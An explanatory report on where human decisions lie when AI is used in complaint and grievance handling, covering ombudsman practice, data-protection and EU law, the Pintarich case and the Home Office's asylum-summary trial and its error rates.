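# Human-visible decision points in AI-assisted grievance and complaint handling

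## How complaints are handled and what AI now does in them

A complaint is an expression of dissatisfaction that asks an organisation, or a body above it, for a response or remedy. Councils, hospitals, banks, landlords and online platforms receive them. A worker's complaint to an employer under a set procedure is usually called a grievance, and the two normally have to keep working together while the employer deals with it. The organisation usually gets the first chance to put things right. If the complainant (the person who complained) is still unhappy, an outside body such as an ombudsman may take on the complaint. An ombudsman investigates complaints independently, usually for free and less formally than a court.

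Two British schemes supply much of the evidence on AI in complaint handling. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, received 214,600 complaints in 2025/26, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which deals with English councils and social care, received 27,625 in 2025-26, a third more than the year before, according to its *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. Both schemes are introducing AI and promise that people will go on making the decisions, but this promise doesn't specify which steps count as decisions. By the time anyone signs a decision letter, staff or software have already settled what the complaint is about, how urgent it is and which facts go in the file.

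### The stages of a complaint

Procedures vary, and a small firm may get through several stages in one phone call, but most complaints follow roughly the same order.

At intake, the organisation receives the complaint and records it. In January 2026 the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman launched an AI assistant that explains how to complain and which matters the office can look at (*Introducing the new virtual assistant*). Other chatbots help people write the complaint. *Grahak-Nyay* (Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Indian consumers that asks for the details one question at a time, suggests remedies under consumer law and drafts the complaint.

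Staff then triage new complaints by urgency, subject and eligibility. A complaint can end at this stage. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Birmingham City Council (26 003 180)* (2026), Miss X complained that the council had given a family court an inaccurate report. The ombudsman closed the case after initial enquiries because the law bars it from investigating what happens in court. The Financial Ombudsman Service is adding a registration stage and new powers to dismiss certain cases, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026).

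Financial firms increasingly use AI for triage, to route complaints and to gauge a customer's mood from the wording. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told a regulator's review of AI in retail finance that rigid or opaque software could filter out people whose vulnerability is complex or unusual. The service receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, but this offers little reassurance because customers whom software has put in the wrong queue may never find out.

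The complainant's account is often unclear or incomplete, and someone has to ask them for more information. *AI in complaints* (2026), Ombudsman Western Australia's guide for public agencies, recommends that staff phone or write to complainants and ask them to describe the problem and the outcome they want in their own words. A chatbot such as Grahak-Nyay can also ask questions.

During the investigation, a case handler collects documents, hears the organisation's side and compares the two. The local government ombudsman has been looking at using AI for administrative tasks at this stage. The financial scheme wants AI to help its staff identify the central issue in a case faster. Wiltshire Council, in the west of England, is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies, according to *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of Guardian reporting.

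Many schemes then show both sides a provisional view and invite comments. At the Financial Ombudsman Service, an investigator issues an initial assessment, and either side can ask for an ombudsman to decide instead. The ombudsman may circulate a provisional decision first. New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, has endorsed AI drafting for the related task of answering information requests. He said in the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) that AI can help agencies prepare a "first cut" of a reply, including proposed redactions. Complainants use AI to respond to provisional views.

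The decision-maker is the person who has the authority to settle the complaint and answers for the outcome. The ombudsman bodies reserve this decision for people. Harris (2026), the financial scheme's chief operating officer, wrote in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI will never replace the judgement of the scheme's experts.

If the complaint succeeds, the remedy can be an apology, money, a fresh look at the case or a change of practice. English authorities act on 99.9% of the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's formal recommendations, though they did so late more than 750 times last year. Neither Harris nor the Ombudsman describes any use of AI in choosing remedies or checking that they are carried out.

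The last stage is review by a more senior manager, an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court, depending on where the complaint began. AI affects this stage indirectly. The Financial Ombudsman Service has found that in some types of case, parties who rely heavily on AI take more entrenched positions, which affects how many cases reach a final determination.

### Why fluent text can be wrong

Most of the tools that summarise, ask questions and draft use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The model writes a reply by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word to the text so far.

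That process does not in itself check anything against the statute book. A legal citation has a regular format (two names, a year, a court), and a model trained on thousands of them can produce a new one for a case that never took place, which is usually called a hallucination. A case handler may not notice the invented citation because it reads as smoothly as a real one, without the clumsy prose that sometimes shows that a human writer is bluffing.

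Developers reduce the problem by giving the model documents to work from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the Indian chatbot, one model call rewrites the user's message as a self-contained query. The system then finds the four best-matching entries in a library of questions and answers on consumer law, and the model writes its reply from those entries and the conversation so far. Ganatra and colleagues also instructed the model to say so when the library holds no answer, but they still called hallucination a major concern. They had another AI model grade 65 conversations, and the chatbot scored 4.65 out of five for helpfulness and 3.61 for accuracy.

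Their chatbot ran on a small model from 2024. Far more capable models now exist, many with web search built in, but invented law remains a problem. In October 2026, New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman was still warning the public that AI can cite legislation and cases that do not exist. Complaint bodies rarely know which tool a complainant used, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from older or cheaper models.

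### What fairness requires, and of whom

The legal standard for handling a dispute properly is procedural fairness, which in the United States falls under due process. In outline, it has four parts. The people affected need notice of what the decision-maker is considering and what the other side has said. They also need a hearing, which may be on paper but must give them a real chance to put their case. The decision-maker must be impartial, with no stake in the result and an open mind. Finally, the decision-maker should give reasons, so that the loser can see how their arguments were treated and decide whether to challenge the result. The requirement to give reasons is the least secure of the four. English common law imposes no general duty to give them, though statutes often do and courts have required reasons in many settings.

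Each duty requires more when the stakes are higher. A complaint about a missed bin collection may need only one letter from each side, while one about the loss of a home needs much more. The duties also protect the organisation or official complained about, who has as much interest as the complainant in an accurate account of the allegations.

These duties come mainly from administrative law, which governs public power. Plenty of complaint handling lies outside it.

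| Who handles the complaint | Main source of duties | Where an unfair process can be challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Statute and the common-law duty of fairness | An ombudsman, or a court by judicial review |
| Statutory ombudsman schemes | Their founding Acts and the common-law duty of fairness | A court, by judicial review |
| Employers in Britain | Employment law, the contract and the Acas Code | An employment tribunal, as part of a wider claim |
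| Online platforms | The EU's Digital Services Act; Britain's Online Safety Act | Regulators; in the EU, also certified dispute bodies |
| Ordinary companies | Contract, consumer law and any rules for their sector | The courts, or a sector ombudsman where one exists |

A scheme's founding Act sets its limits as well as its powers. Miss X lost because of one such limit, in the Local Government Act 1974. Parliament created the financial scheme under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to resolve complaints "fairly and reasonably, quickly, and with minimal formality", in the words of the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Plans and Budget 2026/27 consultation*. Those aims conflict when submissions grow long.

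The main text for employers in Britain is the code of practice from Acas, the public body that conciliates workplace disputes. It calls for an investigation, a meeting, a written outcome and a right of appeal. Ignoring the code does not by itself give the worker a claim, but if the worker wins certain other claims, a tribunal can raise the award by up to 25% for an unreasonable failure to follow it. *AI-driven grievances require ‘human centred’ response from UK firms*, a briefing by the law firm Pinsent Masons, points out that the code applies in the same way when a worker has drafted the grievance with AI.

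Online platforms have newer duties under the Digital Services Act. Platforms of every size must tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account, and all but the smallest must run an internal complaints system that does not decide by automated means alone. An ordinary shop or gym has no such obligation. A court can quash a council's decision if the council refused to hear the person's side, but it cannot set aside a gym's reply to a member for that reason, though the member can sue over a broken contract. Data protection law in Britain and the EU places conditions on solely automated decisions, those taken without meaningful human involvement, whether the organisation is public or private.

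### Complaints written with AI

Complainants also use AI, and complaint bodies have begun to publish figures on this. In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. The service called this an early analysis of a small sample and did not give the sample's size. The estimate covers only people who replied to an investigator's initial assessment, so it is a poor guide to the share of all complaints that involve AI. A month later, Harris described what appear to be the same cases as "generated or heavily assisted" by AI, which is a stronger claim than the service made.

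Recognising AI drafting is guesswork. Ombudsman Western Australia lists signs such as formal or legal language, rigid structure, repeated phrases and a forgotten "[insert information]". A solicitor or an anxious person with a template could produce any of these except the forgotten placeholder. The office sensibly tells agencies that AI use does not matter if they can understand the problem.

A caseworker can spend days checking a long submission that took minutes to write. The Financial Ombudsman Service has received submissions of about 200 pages, full of inaccuracies, in answer to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. These came from professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of any award, and not from individual consumers. In The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*, Reana Steyn, who heads South Africa's National Financial Ombud, says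 that complaints that once took a paragraph or two now run to 150 pages, often with fake case law, and that staff must research the citations whether or not they are real. An association of British local-government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times their former length, according to 凤凰网.

Some of this text does a lot of good. Harris credits AI with helping people who face language or literacy barriers, and people with neurodevelopmental conditions, to describe complicated experiences clearly. AI may also have improved the arguments in some of the AI-assisted replies in the financial scheme's sample. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that the effort required used to limit contact with public bodies, because people avoided anything slow or technical. A rise in complaints may therefore include many good ones that nobody would have written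 before.

Newer figures show how many complaints are arriving, but not what share AI wrote. The financial scheme expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, about 27% more than it received in 2025/26 (Professional Adviser, *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28*, 2026). The Property Ombudsman received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause, alongside housing reform and greater awareness of rights. Amerdeep Clarke, the local government ombudsman, attributes the 33% rise in local government complaints to the gap between what residents expect and what councils provide, and does not mention AI.

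*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the widest survey so far. It identifies 84 cases, across 11 of the 12 countries searched, in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. Ten of these cases concerned regulatory complaints and reporting. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the 84 cases and more numerous in 60%. The paper makes no causal claim, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. Its method is also more likely to pick up long documents, because officials notice odd prose more readily than a few extra short forms. The evidence that AI has made complaints longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has made them more common.

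Organisations are also using AI to respond. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments brought in AI tools of their own, nearly always for a single step. In 14, they made it harder to submit anything, for example by blocking some senders. Steyn says that financial firms in South Africa now use AI to reply to complaints, which gives the ombud more to read. Laura Kennedy, an employment lawyer at Pinsent Masons, advises British employers to stay out of "a battle of the AI responses" and to meet the employee and talk. That is good advice for a manager with one grievance, but an office with thousands of open files, some of them 200 pages long, has a strong reason to let software read them first and give the case handler a summary.

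## When a step counts as a decision

An office that lets software read its complaints first can still promise that people make the decisions. But staff may see some steps as routine administration even though they matter a great deal to complainants, such as assigning a complaint to a queue or closing a case because the complainant has stopped replying.

A decision point is a step that settles something the complainant could have reason to contest. It is visible if a named person knows that the case has reached it, and if the complainant can later find out about it and challenge it. Whether a step settles anything depends on what happens afterwards in practice. For example, a label settles which team handles a complaint if nobody looks at it again, but it settles nothing if a case handler checks it afresh a week later.

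### Tasks, recommendations and final decisions

A task doesn't settle any question about the complaint. Software that copies an address from a letter into a form may get a digit wrong, but both sides would agree on the correction once they saw the mistake. At a decision point, they might still disagree about what the right result was.

Whether a recommendation counts as a decision depends on what the person who can accept or reject it does with it. When software proposes closing a case, case handlers make the decision if they read the file and sometimes keep the case open, but the software has already made it if they accept every proposal. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* describes this problem in recruitment, where Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that many employers called their hiring tools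 decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The finding concerns job applicants, but staff with a long list of suggested closures have similar reasons to approve them without review.

A final decision disposes of the whole complaint, and courts usually do not intervene before it is made. Australia's main federal statute on judicial review generally covers only decisions that are "final or operative and determinative", a test that came up in the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). This limit makes sense for courts, since few cases would finish if people could sue over every intermediate step, but it suits complainants less well because so much is settled before the final decision.

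A step counts as a decision only if an objection to it would bear on the result, timing or scope of the case. This limits the definition, even though a determined complainant can object to anything. An office can recognise a decision point without having a person carry out the step by hand, but somebody has to answer for the step, and the complainant has to be able to find out about it.

### Five hard cases

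If software ranks a complaint as non-urgent, the ranking makes very little difference in an office that reaches every complaint within a week. In an office with a six-month queue, a woman who complains that the council has cut her mother's home care may get her answer after her mother has gone into a residential home. This can happen without anyone considering her complaint and rejecting it. The judges in Pintarich discussed an earlier case in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court in that case held that when the shire granted one permit, it also decided to refuse the other. A low ranking is less final than a refusal, because the office does eventually reach the complaint, but if the wait is long enough, the ranking is a decision point.

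Labelling is harder to recognise as a decision. A man writes that a receptionist ignored him for forty minutes while she served everyone else, and adds near the end that he was the only Black person in the room. Software labels the complaint "service quality". The label may determine which team handles the complaint, what questions they ask and which legal standard they apply. The man may receive a reply about waiting times that never mentions race and, because he got an answer, never find out how his complaint was labelled. The Equality Act 2010 usually gives people six months to bring a claim about services in the county court, and an open complaint doesn't normally pause that period. Choosing the label takes judgement, unlike copying an address, because people can disagree in good faith about whether a passage alleges discrimination.

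The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman normally expects people to complain within twelve months of learning about the problem. Counting the twelve months is a task that software can do. Someone also has to judge when the complainant first knew enough to complain, and whether there is good reason to accept a late complaint. Both judgements are decision points because they are open to argument. For example, a daughter who obtains her father's care records two years after his death could make a case on either point.

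Merging two complaints is a decision point whenever an allegation, a date or a requested remedy could be lost. It does no harm when one complaint is an accidental copy of the other. But suppose a tenant complains about damp in March and about a rude inspector in June. If the merged file is headed only "damp" and dated only June, the complaint about the inspector is lost, and the earlier events may seem to fall outside a time limit. When two neighbours complain about the same official, merging their complaints can also reveal one person's allegations to the other and turn two independent accounts into one.

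The last case is a complaint that software closes because the complainant hasn't replied within a limit a manager once set, say 28 days. No one weighs any evidence, but this is clearly a decision point because it ends the complaint, and the complainant may have reasons to contest the closure. The email may have gone to a spam folder, the question may have made no sense, or they may have been in hospital.

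### Where three offices draw the line

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, revised its public statement on AI in April 2026. The office uses AI to write short summaries of complaints, which help staff find the right team and pick out the most urgent cases. It promises never to use these summaries to decide what action to take on a complaint. AI also fills in complaint forms from letters and emails, but an officer has to confirm the entries. Officers make all statutory decisions and write all communications with complainants about their complaints.

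The best argument for not counting allocation and triage as decisions is that staff can undo them. The officer who receives the complaint can read it, send it to another team or move it up the queue. An office with a backlog may also find urgent cases sooner by reading summaries than by opening the post in order of arrival. The argument holds if the officer does read the complaint and the wait is short. The office also states that it does not use AI in making decisions, which is true only if setting the order of the queue doesn't count as a decision.

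Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman handles complaints about the National Health Service in England and about UK government departments. Under its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026), only people will decide complaints that have passed triage. The policy provides for decisions by AI alone before that point, though the office may not yet make any. The office accepts legal responsibility for any decision AI makes alone, and complainants can ask for a person to review it. Complainants also have a right to know what role AI played.

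The case for letting software turn complaints away at triage is that many of these complainants have come to the wrong body, or haven't yet complained to the hospital concerned, and a same-day answer gets them to the right place sooner. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman also calls these outcomes decisions, which is more candid than treating triage as administration. But triage can include questions that need judgement, such as whether to accept a late complaint. A complainant turned away by software also has to know enough, and have enough energy left, to ask for a person.

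*A Modest Outline for an "AI Policy" for an Ombuds Office* (Rowe, 2026) would keep AI out of individual cases altogether. It is a draft for brainstorming, with the byline "by AI, with assistance from Mary Rowe", and is meant for organisational ombuds offices, which give employees or students confidential, informal help with a problem. Staff could use AI for brochures, generic templates and invented role-plays, but not to transcribe a conversation, summarise case notes or suggest options for a dispute, even with the names removed.

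An office of this kind offers confidentiality and doesn't normally make findings or impose outcomes, so a rule about decisions would do little for it. In a small department, a job title and a date can identify a visitor, so the harm may occur when someone types the story in, regardless of what the software does with it. Rowe therefore draws the line at entering information. The argument is weaker against a system that runs entirely on the office's own computers, and the draft prefers closed systems even for generic work. But visitors may not trust assurances that a system is closed, and a flat ban is easy to explain to them.

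The three approaches differ most clearly on a complaint that arrives thirteen months after the events. At the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an officer would decide whether to accept it, though an AI summary might already have helped put it in a slow queue. The British policy could allow software to reject it at triage, with a person available for review. An ombuds who followed Rowe's draft would have no role in the case. The British office describes triage more accurately, but the Australian approach is safer for a complainant with a borderline case.

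### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is for a contract or consent, the safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

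The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers chose whether to lend.

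The court rejected that argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, so producing a score counts as the decision where the score plays a "determining role". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court also refused to accept SCHUFA's view because it would have left OQ without an explanation from either party. The agency would have owed none because it did not decide, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score worked. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has invoked the right.

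Complaint bodies can't avoid Article 22 just by calling an AI's output preparatory. If software scores complaints for merit and staff close nearly all those with low scores, a court could well treat the score as the decision. The analogy with SCHUFA has limits. An ombudsman that runs its own software both produces the score and acts on it, so it could explain the result, and the gap that concerned the CJEU would be smaller. SCHUFA's scores predicted how a person would behave, whereas a triage tool may assess only the text of a complaint. A delay of a few days is also unlikely to affect anyone as much as being refused a loan.

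The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025. In October 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described Article 22 as current law and linked an €825 million fine on Uber to it.

### Platforms and high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is more direct, because it deals specifically with complaints. Article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone and requires "the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". This rule has applied to platforms generally since February 2024. Users don't have to show a significant effect, so it protects even someone who has had one comment removed. But it covers only the decision on the complaint, so platforms can still let software choose which complaints staff see first. "Supervision" may also require less than having a person read each case.

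The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, instead places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Its list of these systems includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also includes AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court), which many consumer ombudsmen provide. The Act's preamble limits the entry to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, so it may not cover a body that can only make recommendations.

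Article 6(3) then exempts some systems on the list, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. The preamble's examples of procedural tasks include sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications. These resemble two of the hard cases above, the discrimination label and the merger, and a supplier would probably claim the exemption for both. But the exemption applies only if the system does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making, and it never applies to a system that profiles people. A label that misroutes a discrimination complaint does influence the outcome, so a supplier that relied only on the word "sorting" would have a weak case.

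The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the duties may not yet bind complaint bodies.

### Britain's rules since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions taken on or after 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The amended chapter, *Rights of the data subject*, requires an organisation that takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement to tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Ministers can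 make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin and religion. An organisation can take a significant decision based even partly on such data by automated means alone only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest. Almost every complaint about the National Health Service contains health data, and a discrimination complaint will often mention race or religion. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman would therefore have to meet this stricter test before software alone could turn away many of its complainants. The office approved its policy on 4 February 2026, the day before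 the new rules began, and the policy still sets out the old ones.

Much depends on which steps count as significant decisions. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) published on 31 March 2026, defines a decision as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. Refusing someone access to a public service has a legal effect, and the guidance gives housing support, visas and permits as examples. An ombudsman's investigation fits less clearly, because most ombudsmen can choose what to investigate. Still, software that ends a complaint about lost housing probably makes a significant decision.

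The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the same draft, gives an example close to complaint triage, in which hospital software sorts patients by urgency using their symptoms and history. This is automated decision-making if staff have no meaningful involvement. The regulator adds that AI summaries of meetings are unlikely to fall under the rules in most cases. A complaint summary that is only kept on file is closer to the meeting example. If it sets the order of a long queue, it is closer to the hospital example, although delay is usually more dangerous for patients than for complainants.

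The draft is demanding about what a person must do. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, enough training to understand the system, and the relevant facts, and has to step in before the decision takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because some decisions go unchecked. Nor does typing in the data. A review that a complainant requests after a rejection is therefore a safeguard for an automated decision, and does not turn it into a human one. (Whether reviewers catch errors is a separate question.)

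However, the ICO doesn't treat the automatic application of a simple rule as a decision by the system. Its example is a business that has chosen in advance which payment cards to accept. Closing every complaint after 28 days of silence looks much the same. If so, a complainant who didn't reply because they were in hospital would have no claim to these safeguards, even though the software had ended the case. They would have to rely on the scheme's own rules or the general duty of fairness.

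All this guidance may change. The regulator's consultation closed on 29 May, and the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, but Arnold & Porter does not expect it to take effect until 2027 (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

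### Pintarich and the computer-generated letter

Australian judges have dealt with the reverse problem, in which an agency sent out what looked like a decision and later denied having made one. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to cancel. An official keyed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter stated that the tax office would accept payment of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this sum included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed interest.

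The Federal Court of Australia found for the tax office by two to one. The majority agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the debt. But they held that a decision needs both a conclusion, reached through a mental process, and an outward act that expresses it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter was not a decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

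Justice Kerr dissented. An official with the authority to decide had sent a letter that anyone would take for a decision, and Kerr thought the agency should not be able to disown it by pointing to what the official had privately intended. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since agencies were already relying on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and argued that the legal idea of a decision could not be "static". Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, used the case to ask whether traditional doctrines still suit the digital age. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

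The majority called their test a general statement that might not fit every issue, and some Australian statutes already treat a computer's decision as the agency's own. Even so, the ruling matters more now that complaint bodies are using or considering AI to draft replies. If an office sends an AI-written rejection of a complaint that no officer has considered, then on the majority's reasoning it may not have decided the complaint at all. That would help a complainant who wants the office to start again, but it could defeat one who needs a decision to challenge in court. On Kerr's approach, the letter would count as the decision it appears to be, and the office would have to defend it.

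## What AI summaries leave out or change

An officer who considers a complaint before rejecting it may still have read only a summary. A summary keeps what seems likely to matter to the reader and drops the rest of the source record, which consists of the complainant's own words and documents and any recording or transcript. Johari (2026), writing about asylum interviews, contrasts AI summaries with search tools, which bring up existing passages. A generative model writes new text, and its training and the wording of its instructions affect what it includes. People who summarise also write new text, so the useful questions are how often a summary goes wrong and whether anyone would notice.

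### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a man complains that a hospital ward sent him home by taxi at eleven at night. He writes that he had told two nurses he lived alone and couldn't climb his stairs, and that he spent the night in a chair in the hall. He adds that the meals were cold all week.

If the summary includes him falling on the stairs, that detail is invented, but it fits the letter's story well enough that a busy reader might not question it.

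A summary can leave something out even when every statement in it is true. Suppose it covers the taxi and the night in the chair but not the conversation with the nurses about the stairs. The hospital can then reply that staff had no way of knowing about the stairs, and the case handler has no reason to doubt this.

A summary can make a complaint sound milder or harsher than it was. "The patient was disappointed with the time of his discharge" barely reads as a complaint, while "The patient alleges that staff abandoned him" adds an accusation that he didn't make and may now have to defend.

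A summary that keeps all the facts can still mislead by changing their order. If the summary opens with the cold meals and mentions the taxi last, the complaint seems to be about catering, and the catering manager may answer it.

Omission is the hardest of these faults to notice. A case handler who doubts the fall can search the letter for it, and one who finds "disappointed" a little mild can check the man's own words. But nothing in the summary would prompt anyone to look for the nurses. The only sure way to find an omission is to read the whole record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Checkers may also disagree about whether a missing fact was important, whereas they would rarely disagree about an invented fall. The man would spot the gap at once if someone showed him the summary.

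### The Home Office trial

Some of the most detailed official figures on AI summaries come from asylum claims. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides these claims after an interview whose transcript can exceed 50 pages. In 2024 it tested Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that uses an LLM to condense the transcript for the caseworker deciding the claim. It published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

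The trial ran for two eight-week periods in two offices, which the department chose because they were available. Sixty caseworkers had the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it each time. They logged their own times, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

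Technical specialists checked every summary before any caseworker used it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. In a survey, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Those summaries had already passed the specialists' check, so the figure is little guide to how far caseworkers would trust unscreened ones. The department based its survey results on 26 responses, so the 23% seems to represent only six people. Only 42% of respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

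The screening also limits what the trial can show about decisions, because the tool was tested only with a specialist checking its output. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups, found that similar proportions met the quality standard, and did not attribute any of the failures to the tool. But the department's quality assessments were not very reliable. Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that only 38% of senior caseworkers' checks on such assessments were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, and called this an improvement on the previous twelve months, which included the trial.

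The Home Office also interviewed 11 users, and none thought that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because people who don't know what a summary left out can't easily tell whether the omission affected their decision.

People working without AI would not necessarily have produced a better account. Inspectors calculated that 54% of asylum decisions met the Home Office's quality standard in the year to October 2025, though the department put the figure at 62%. In the case files, they found that staff had explored important facts inadequately and recorded them poorly. An AI summary with a one-in-eleven chance of a fault might compare well with a tired caseworker's notes. The trial can't show whether it would, because it compared people who had AI summaries with people who had none, and nobody scored human summaries of the same transcripts.

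### What 1,000 summaries would save

At the trial's rates, 1,000 cases would produce about 90 faulty summaries and save 383 hours, or a little over four hours per faulty summary. This doesn't count time spent checking. If someone spent ten minutes comparing each summary with its transcript, the saving would fall to 217 hours. If each check took more than 23 minutes, the office would save no time, and half-hour checks would take 117 hours more than the summaries saved.

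Keeping the trial's screening would lower the break-even point. The office would save no time on the 90 rejected summaries and 349 hours on the other 910, before subtracting the time specialists spend screening. If screening took more than about 21 minutes per summary, it would take more time than the summaries saved. The evaluation doesn't report how long the specialists spent on screening.

Page references would make checks faster, but the designers left them out of the trial to keep the tool simple. Some users said they saved very little time without them. References would help a reader confirm what is in the summary, but not find passages it omits.

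Ministers say both that the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read every document. Both claims could be true, because a reader who already knows the outline of a case can get through fifty pages faster, and users did describe the summary as a refresher. Illingworth (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, that the claims conflict because the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces reading the transcript. But the caseworkers' own time logs can't show whether they read more efficiently or skimmed, and someone who skims is more likely to miss what the summary left out.

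Complaint bodies probably won't save 23 minutes on each case, because most complaints are much shorter than an asylum transcript. The submissions of 150 or 200 pages that some financial ombudsmen now receive are closer in length, but they mix argument, documents and dubious case law, so a tool that works well on interviews might not work well on them.

### What has emerged since the rollout

The tool went live on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, cited the trial's 9% figure in *Asylum* when answering a parliamentary question about error rates. Another question asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". In that reply, Norris did not mention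 any screening of the kind used in the trial.

Most of what is known about the tool's live use comes from parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, gathered many of the answers in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample. Illingworth gives the first-stage figures as 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for.

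These results and the trial's 9% come from tests that measured different things, although Open Rights Group presents the newer results as worse. In the trial, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the live rule, as Illingworth quotes it, a summary fails if specialists find it useless for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores two or below for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary. A serious omission might still lead a specialist to call the summary useless, but if it doesn't, the department could pass a fluent and accurate summary that left out the main reason for the claim. The rule could also fail an accurate but unhelpful summary, so the share that would have failed the trial's test could be higher or lower than 22%.

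Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, a figure based on an estimate of 70,000 cases because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The small share does little to weaken the estimate of the failure rate. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the rate for all summaries is probably between 16% and 28%. The small share matters much more for the people whose claims the summaries describe. In the trial, a specialist read every summary before a caseworker could rely on it, but with sampling on this scale, caseworkers receive nearly all summaries without a specialist having read them.

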